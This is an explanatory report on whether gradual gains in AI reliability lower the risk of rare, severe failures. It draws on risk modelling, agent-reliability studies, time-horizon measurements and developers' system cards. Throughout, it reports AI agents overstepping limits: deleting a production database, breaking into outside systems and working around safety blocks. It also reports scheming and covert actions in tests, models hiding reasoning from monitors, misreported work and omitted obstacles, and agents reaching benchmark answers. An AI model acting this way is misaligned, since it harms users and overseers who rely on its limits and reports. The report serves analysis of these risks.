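# Gradual reliability gains and rare, severe failures in deployed AI

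## What is being compared, and in what terms

General-purpose AI systems are programs that handle many kinds of tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Most of the familiar ones are built on large language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. An AI agent is a general-purpose system with access to tools. It can plan several steps, edit files, run programs or operate a website with little or no human oversight.

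The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems became less likely to make many kinds of mistakes, such as presenting invented facts as true, in the year after January 2025. As a result, companies put far more systems to commercial use. The report also found that the systems still often make mistakes on complex tasks, and that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical work.

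A few failures since the start of 2025 have been much more severe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a running service's live database despite instructions not to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A falling failure rate in AI systems lowers the risk of a disaster if all kinds of failure become rarer in the same proportion and people use the systems no more than before. If either condition doesn't hold, the risk can rise even while the failure rate falls year after year.

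### Reliability, alignment and failure

Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job over repeated use and changing conditions. A test score captures only part of this. Suppose two agents each fail on one task in ten. One always fails on the same recognisable tasks, so its users learn to do those themselves, while the other fails at random, so its users have to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several things separately: whether repeated runs give the same result, whether performance holds up under small changes in wording or conditions, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and how much harm it does when it violates set limits.

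Alignment here means how far a system's actions match what its developers and users intend, including limits they did not spell out. Researchers define the term differently. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define it to cover intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that current work tends to stress behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds social norms and leaves open whose intentions count. Defining alignment by actions suits a comparison of failures because people can observe and count actions.

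Reliability and alignment overlap, since both refer to what somebody intended, but an agent can have more of one than the other. It might finish every task it receives but open private files its user would not want it to read. Neither property guarantees that nobody gets hurt. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it meets its intent. A system can do exactly what its developer intended and still injure someone the developer never considered.

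The failure rate is the chance of failure per unit of use, such as a query, an action, a mile or an hour. An agent may take a hundred actions to answer one request, so its failure rate per action will look far better than its rate per request. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures can occur. (TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains that flood and earthquake engineers instead use the word for the people and property in the danger zone.) Severity is the harm done by one failure.

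Most failures are routine errors, such as a wrong answer, a bug in code, or an invented precedent that a lawyer catches before filing. A serious failure is one whose harm is large or hard to reverse. The distinction depends mainly on the consequences, not the type of mistake. An invented number is a nuisance in a pub quiz but dangerous in a prescription. Mistakes are also more likely to be serious when an agent makes them, because a person can discard a chatbot's answer after reading it, while an agent may already have acted.

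Official definitions draw a similar boundary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a "disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Both definitions require actual harm. The paper classifies near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, as "hazards", so a count of incidents alone omits them.

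### Accidents and misuse

People can also use AI to cause harm deliberately, for example through fraud or a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates such malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. The question about falling failure rates concerns accidents, meaning malfunctions. Better reliability does not protect against misuse and could make it worse, because a more reliable system is also more useful to a fraudster.

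Some cases are close to the boundary. If an agent breaks into a company's network and no person told it to, the event is an accident, even if it resembles a crime. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent that reads them follows them instead of its user's instructions. Such an attack involves both a person's malice and a weakness in the system. Rabanser and colleagues exclude these attacks from their measurements of reliability, and this report does the same to keep the comparison cleaner.

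Published incident counts often do not separate malfunctions from misuse. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers both malfunctions and misuse, whether intentional or unintentional. A rise in incidents under that definition could reflect more criminal misuse, less reliable systems or greater overall use of AI.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The most widely used account of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be if it did. The answers form a list. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

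R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

To plot the list, an analyst sorts the rows from least to most damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom row up. Each running total is the chance of suffering at least that row's level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these totals a risk curve. Its height at the left shows how likely any damage is, and how far it extends to the right shows how large the damage could become.

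"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) argues that risk is better described as "probability and consequence" than by the common formula "probability times consequence". Multiplication equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance whenever their products match, although the two are plainly different to live with. Even a single curve of probability against consequence leaves out analysts' uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, so the paper proposes a family of curves to show it.

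Critics of a well-known American study of reactor safety had also objected that any list of scenarios is finite and may omit the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row called "other" for everything nobody has thought of, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. The main evidence is that no such event has happened yet. That counts for a good deal after decades of operation, but much less for agents that have been in wide use for only a few years and whose abilities keep changing.

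The same framework is now used for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses it alongside an international product safety standard that defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

### Expected loss and what it hides

For all the objections, a single number is convenient, and the usual choice is the expected loss, the average loss per year that a given pattern of failures would produce over the long run:

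expected loss = exposure × failure rate × average severity

The product of the first two factors is the expected number of failures. Multiplying that by the third gives the expected harm. TU Delft writes the same quantity as a sum over scenarios, multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage.

A hypothetical assistant that people use 10 million times a year causes, in an average year, 1,000 losses of $1,000 and one loss of $10 million. Its failure rate is therefore 1,001 in 10 million, or about one in 10,000 uses. The small losses total $1 million and the large one is $10 million, so the expected annual loss is $11 million. The average severity is about $11,000 per failure, although every actual loss is either $1,000 or $10 million.

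Now the developer halves the number of small losses. Failures drop from 1,001 to 501, and the developer can truthfully say that the assistant fails half as often. The expected loss falls by 4.5%, from $11 million to $10.5 million. Average severity nearly doubles, to about $21,000, although no individual failure has become worse. On a risk curve, the left end falls by half and the right end stays where it was.

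The table gives this case with some variations. It assumes that the large loss, like the small ones, grows in proportion to use.

| Change from the starting point | Failures a year | Expected loss a year | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | $11.0 million | – |
| Small losses halve | 501 | $10.5 million | −4.5% |
| Large loss becomes half as likely | 1,000.5 | $6.0 million | −45% |
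| Small losses halve, large loss becomes 10% more likely | 501.1 | $11.5 million | +4.5% |
| Small losses halve per use, use doubles | 1,002 | $21.0 million | +91% |

Expected loss reflects the large event, which barely affects a plain failure rate, but it doesn't show how the losses are spread. If the yearly $10 million loss is replaced by a $100 million loss that strikes once in ten years on average, the expected loss is still $11 million a year. Yet a company that could absorb $10 million every year might not survive losing $100 million at once. In most years, the accounts would now show only the small losses. If the developer halved those, recorded losses in those years would also halve, and the system would look twice as safe to anyone reading the accounts.

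The average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. A thousand losses of $1,000, spread over a year and a thousand customers, are an ordinary cost of business. If a faulty update causes all of them in the same hour, the total is the same, but support staff cannot keep up, and the backup service, which runs on the same model, fails too. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many units, or several safeguards, fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same underlying model, or with the same tools, may fail together, though it finds little evidence of this so far from deployed systems. Perset and Aranda make the related point that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

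Measuring damage in money is a simplification, because deaths, lost privacy and destroyed records do not convert neatly into dollars. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick let the damage in each row have several dimensions. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short guide to its definitions, lists reversibility as one dimension of harm. Two deleted databases may be worth the same to their owners, but if one has a recent backup, its deletion is only an inconvenience.

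Measurements of AI agents already have these problems. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of the violation, and subtracting the product from one. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who warned against this multiplication. Their severity scale also gives a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low one, whereas the large loss in the example above is 10,000 times the small one. But they keep this score out of their overall reliability average and judge any decline in safety separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine in the average.

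### What the balance depends on

Which failures become rarer matters more than how many do. In the example, removing every small loss would save $1 million a year, and so would making the large loss just 10% less likely. Developers find frequent errors easily, because users report them daily, and can check within days whether a fix has worked. They get no such feedback on an event that happens once a year. If the methods that remove common errors also make the rare ones less likely, the whole curve drops and the optimistic reading of falling failure rates is right. If those methods don't affect the rare ones, the gain is real but small. And if an owner gives an agent the password to the production database because its record has improved, the chance of the large loss may go up.

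Growth in use can then cancel the remaining reduction in expected loss. After the small losses halve, a rise of less than 5% in use brings the expected loss back to $11 million. Doubling use raises it to $21 million, with about as many failures as at the start. The assistant is then safer per use than it was, but the expected yearly loss to society has nearly doubled. A good deal of the disagreement about whether AI is getting safer comes from some people meaning the loss per use and others meaning the total.

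The size of the worst possible event is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If the large loss were $100 million a year, halving the small ones would cut the total by half of one percent. Where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are common enough to make up much of the total, the worst loss on record may be a poor guide to the worst one possible. For an AI agent, the worst possible loss depends less on how often the agent errs than on what it can reach, which could be one person's calendar, a company's servers, or the systems of other companies that never agreed to use it.

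## How AI systems become more reliable, and how fast

Developers improve a model mostly by repeating one cycle. When someone finds a failure, the developer collects examples of it and turns them into a test. Engineers then adjust the training to penalise that behaviour and reward the intended one. Finally, they rerun the test and compare the failure rates before and after the change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model of September 2026, gives examples of each step. OpenAI measures factual errors by taking conversations in which people flagged an earlier model's mistake and checking whether the new model repeats it. The company also trains the model against an automated attacker to make it more resistant to prompt injection. This is security work, but it shows how fast the cycle can operate. In OpenAI's test, Astra's predecessor,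 GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 96.23% of these attacks and Astra withstood 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18.

Once models pass nearly every item in a test, OpenAI replaces it with a harder one, often built from cases that current models still get wrong. The reported error rates are therefore far higher than those in everyday use, and figures from different years can seldom be compared directly.

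Developers need examples of a failure to train against it and to measure it. In a million conversations, a failure that happens once in a hundred turns up about 10,000 times, which is plenty for both, while one that happens once in ten million will probably not turn up at all. Training has a similar limit, because developers cannot penalise an action that the model never takes during training. To find rare failures, they have to invent situations that might provoke them, and they often learn which situations to invent from an accident.

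After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack systems outside their assigned task. Its engineers took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which was off-limits to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra against cheating on other tasks but had not built training exercises to match this test, so the result is some evidence that the training generalized. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and that a count of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

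### The Princeton study

The most detailed independent measurements of agent reliability come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They derived four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics from the definitions used in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same cost | Run each task five times |
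| Robustness | To faults; to changed data formats; to rephrased instructions | Break tools at random, rename fields, paraphrase the request |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is, then compare with the result |
| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | Have a language model check each run for violations |

A calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent can be calibrated without discriminating. For example, one that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score combines both properties.

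The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

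Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a user rephrased a request. Consistency hardly improved. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and don't always use the same one.

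In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, agents' accuracy (the share of tasks completed correctly) ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability varies less partly because the researchers designed its metrics to measure it separately from accuracy. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency on that task. Robustness compares an agent's performance under stress with its performance under normal conditions, so a weak agent can score well if it performs equally badly in both.

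Agents fail less often than they used to. The least accurate agent in the table fails 83% of its tasks, and the most accurate fails 20%. A user's chance of knowing which tasks will fail has improved much less. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 for discrimination, and guessing would score 0.5.

The safety scores, which the researchers keep out of the overall average, are the most relevant to rare disasters. Compliance has clearly improved. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, while the four most accurate did so in 1% to 6%. Severity did not follow the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means no harm, two of those four agents score about 0.5 when they break a rule, while an agent with only 28% accuracy scores 0.73. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind on τ-bench. But each agent made only 130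 attempts (26 tasks, run five times each), so a violation that happens once in a thousand attempts would usually not appear.

The final version of the study, published in 2026, corrected a mistake in the consistency metric. The researchers now compute it for each task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The original formula gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, so one slip in five counted as badly as an even split.

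The Princeton group also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file in a folder the agent could open, the agent could tell from file names which benchmark it was taking, and some agents went directly to websites hosting the solutions. After closing these routes and adding newer models, the group found the same trend. Every new model was clearly more accurate, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

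### Why the slow trend might be wrong

In *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons to doubt their own view that reliability lags behind ability. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. They chose the metrics before running any experiments so that the results could not influence the choice, but other researchers might reasonably choose differently. They also used only two benchmarks, and only one software setup for each.

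Whether reliability in their sense still matters once accuracy is high depends a good deal on the job. A 1% failure rate is fine for drafting emails that somebody reads before sending, even if nobody can predict which drafts will be bad. For an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, it means one wrong decision for every hundred customers. The essay argues that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and that agents based on language models are not on course to reach it.

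The third doubt is whether the trend is a straight line. Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy in Rabanser and colleagues' data, but a straight line through that data would still reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Their data cannot confirm this expectation, since no agent in the study was near 99%. But it fits how the improvement cycle works, because each tenfold cut leaves developers with a tenth as many failures to learn from.

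### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a research non-profit, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Using the older version of its task suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

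Both figures describe the same model on the same tasks. To cut the failure rate from one in two to one in five, a user has to give the model tasks about a tenth as long. Some gap is expected if each additional minute of work brings another chance to fail. The 50% figure is a good measure of what a model can sometimes do, and it suits work where a person can check the result and try again. For work without such a check, even the 80% figure overstates what the model can be trusted to do, since few employers would leave a payments system to someone who gets one job in five wrong.

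### Falling rates of misbehaviour

Developers have also trained models directly against misaligned behaviour, sometimes with large effects. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason through a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious cases remained, and the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

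A year later, OpenAI reported broad falls in failure rates from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In one set of tests, the models worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and OpenAI counted outcomes that the user would not have wanted. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask for approval. Users get the policy by default.

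| Share of test runs with an unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

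Without the policy, Astra's overall rate of unwanted outcomes is less than a fifth of Sol's. With the policy, which is how people actually use the models, Astra's rate is a little over three-fifths lower than Sol's. The policy, a simple written instruction, prevented more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes, including all the destructive actions, without any retraining.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. When a second model had blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without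 clear approval. This simulation is probably the closest of these tests to everyday work, and it shows a smaller gain than most of the purpose-built ones.

Some of that halving in flags could come from less revealing reasoning. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. This doubt does not apply to the planted-flag test, which counted attacks instead of relying on the chain of thought. One critic goes further, arguing in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

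According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra worse than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on at least one serious behaviour. It was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain, in which an attacker tampers with code that other programs rely on. The attacks were simulated and touched no real systems. OpenAI's own tests had measured different limits, so the finding still counts against a general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol.

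### When a newer model gets worse

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 and never released it to the public. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. But Mint reports that it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users.

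These problems may well be connected. An agent that gives up easily finishes fewer tasks, and the obvious remedy is to reward persistence. But a more persistent agent is also more likely to keep going when it reaches a limit that should have stopped it. Task success is easy to measure and comes up in every training run, while unstated limits are harder to score, so training can make agents better at finishing tasks but worse at respecting those limits.

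GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was a partial recovery. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives this problem its own section, "Blocker Deception". In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse at resisting attempts to bypass its rules. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response and is still investigating why it omits obstacles.

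Mowshowitz considers even the unchanged scores a loss, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models grow more capable. That is hard to establish from the scores alone. The omitted obstacles are a more concrete worry. If an agent cannot run the final check on a piece of software and delivers it without saying so, the user sees a finished job, nobody reports a failure, and the developer has nothing to turn into a test.

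## How failure rates add up over steps, users and years

Developers' tests mostly measure the chance that a single run goes wrong. A company that uses an agent all year faces the combined risk of all its runs, which can rise even as the risk per run falls.

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, and the outcome of one use has no effect on the next. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one failure happens in all the remaining cases:

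P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. The formula then becomes

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If each of n trials fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np. When np is far below 1, it roughly equals the chance of at least one failure, so 0.01 expected failures mean a chance of about 1%. That chance is 63% with one expected failure per year, because some years have two or three failures and others have none, and it rises to 95% with three. If failures are not independent, the expected number is still np, but they come in clusters and failure-free periods are more common.

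Errors add up quickly over the steps of a single task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error in only 37% of attempts. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it does so in 90% of attempts.

Suppose a serious failure happens once in ten million uses, and each person in a population of users uses the system 1,000 times a year.

| Who is exposed | Uses a year | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
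|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| A company with 500 users | 500,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| A product with 10,000 users | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| A product with a million users | 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

Someone who used this system for a 40-year career would have a 0.4% chance of ever seeing the failure, and would have good reason to call it safe. But the provider, with a million users, would see about two failures a week.

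### Long tasks and the half-life model

The steps of a real task are hard to count, since a mouse click and an hour of debugging could each be one step. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring tasks by the time a skilled human would need, as METR does for its time horizons. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this time measures a task's difficulty. The agent may take much less or more time.

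Ord's model has a constant hazard rate. In every minute of human-equivalent work, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing. Its success rate then declines with task length t in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t / H₅₀)

H₅₀, the 50% time horizon, is the agent's half-life in this model, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many parts and the agent has to get all of them right. The model predicts the same chance of completing an hour's work whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

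Solving for the length at which the success rate is s gives

H_s = H₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 0.15 times and the 99% horizon 0.014 times. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could complete tasks of just under nine minutes with 99% reliability. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Faster doubling would shorten this delay proportionally.

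METR's measurements only roughly fit the half-life model, which predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Ord used estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, and considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's March 2026 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. That month METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which it describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49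 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

### Why the ratios differ

The hazard may fall during a task, because an agent that gets through the early part has probably understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter that equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls as the task goes on. He found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

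But another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his original paper, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each task, but averaged over all tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 111 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The ratio is low because the harder tasks cause most of the early failures, while most of the successes at longer lengths come from the easier ones.

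Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve cannot show which explanation is right. Hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce the same curve if it has the form METR uses and its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data meet that condition.

Running the same task several times helps show whether failures are random or concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if every run is a coin toss, but half the time if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83%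 of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A good part of the failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that an agent can't do, so trying again will help less than the simple formula implies.

Zhao used this agreement between runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls, and found no clear sign that it falls in any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard, or to tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. The test also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, so it doesn't establish that hazards rise. But it suggests that Ord may have dropped the assumption of a constant hazard too soon.

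For everyday reliability the choice of curve matters a great deal. METR's own curve is

H_s = H₅₀ × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

where β controls how steeply success drops with length. If β is set to match both of Opus 4.5's horizons, its 99% horizon comes out at about seven seconds. The half-life model gives four minutes. Ord notes that the Weibull curve generally puts the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The two curves fit the existing data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that separating them at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, while Kwa and colleagues had 170 and did not trust their data even for a 95% horizon.

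### Small gains per step

The arithmetic that makes long tasks hard also makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete with success rate s, if each step fails with probability p and any error ruins the task:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 69 steps without an error about half the time. With a 0.5% error rate it completes 138 steps half the time, and with 0.1% it completes 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate, even though progress looks as if it has nearly stopped on a test of single steps.

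To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group, dropped below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

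The error rate per step also rose as the task went on. The researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not, and they could handle far longer tasks. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps.

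In a running total, one mistake makes every later value wrong, but in most real work an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and it can handle tasks about ten times as long. There is some evidence that agents have become better at correcting mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed runs by cause and found that 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 by the later o1.

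Recovery does much less for serious failures. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't restore it, even if it notices the mistake at once. For irreversible actions, the assumption that a single error is enough to cause failure is about right, and long runs contain more chances to make one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gave a long-running model more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If the forgotten instruction limits what the agent may access or change, the hazard of a serious failure could rise within a task even as the agent gets better at finishing it.

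### Growing use against falling rates

Over several years, both the amount of use and the failure rate change. Let use grow by a factor *g* each year and the failure rate fall by a factor *d*. Expected failures are then multiplied by g/d every year. Starting from m expected failures in the first year, the total over all time is

m × (1 + g/d + (g/d)² + …) = m / (1 − g/d)

but only if d is larger than g. Otherwise the total has no limit, and a failure will happen sooner or later.

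The table starts with 0.1 expected serious failures in the first year, or about a one in ten chance of at least one, and assumes that usage triples every year.

| | Rate halves each year | Rate falls threefold | Rate falls fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, year 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Year 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Year 4 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Year 5 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
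| Five-year total | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Chance of at least one in five years | 73% | 39% | 26% |
| All-time total | No limit | No limit | 0.40 |
| All-time chance of at least one | 100% | 100% | 33% |

By the fifth year of the first case, the system is 16 times as reliable per use as at the start, but use has grown 81-fold, so the expected number of serious failures a year is about five times as high. If the failure rate per use instead falls fourfold each year, most of the risk comes early, and there is a two-in-three chance that the failure never happens.

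Neither factor can stay constant for long. Twenty years of tripling would multiply use by 3.5 billion. Once use stops growing, any steady percentage fall in the failure rate keeps the expected total of future failures finite. If the rate instead levels off above zero, failures continue at a constant pace for as long as people use the system. The starting figure is also a guess for any real AI system, and if it is ten times too low, so are all the expected numbers in the table.

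d is known best for common failures. In OpenAI's tests with its confirmation policy, unwanted outcomes fell by a factor of 2.7 in one release, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Whether serious failures decline at close to that rate depends on how developers find and remove their causes.

### Faults that almost never show

In engineering, reliability growth is the fall in failure rate that comes from finding and removing faults. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes models that estimate this growth from the amount of testing. American defence planners use these models to help draw up test plans.

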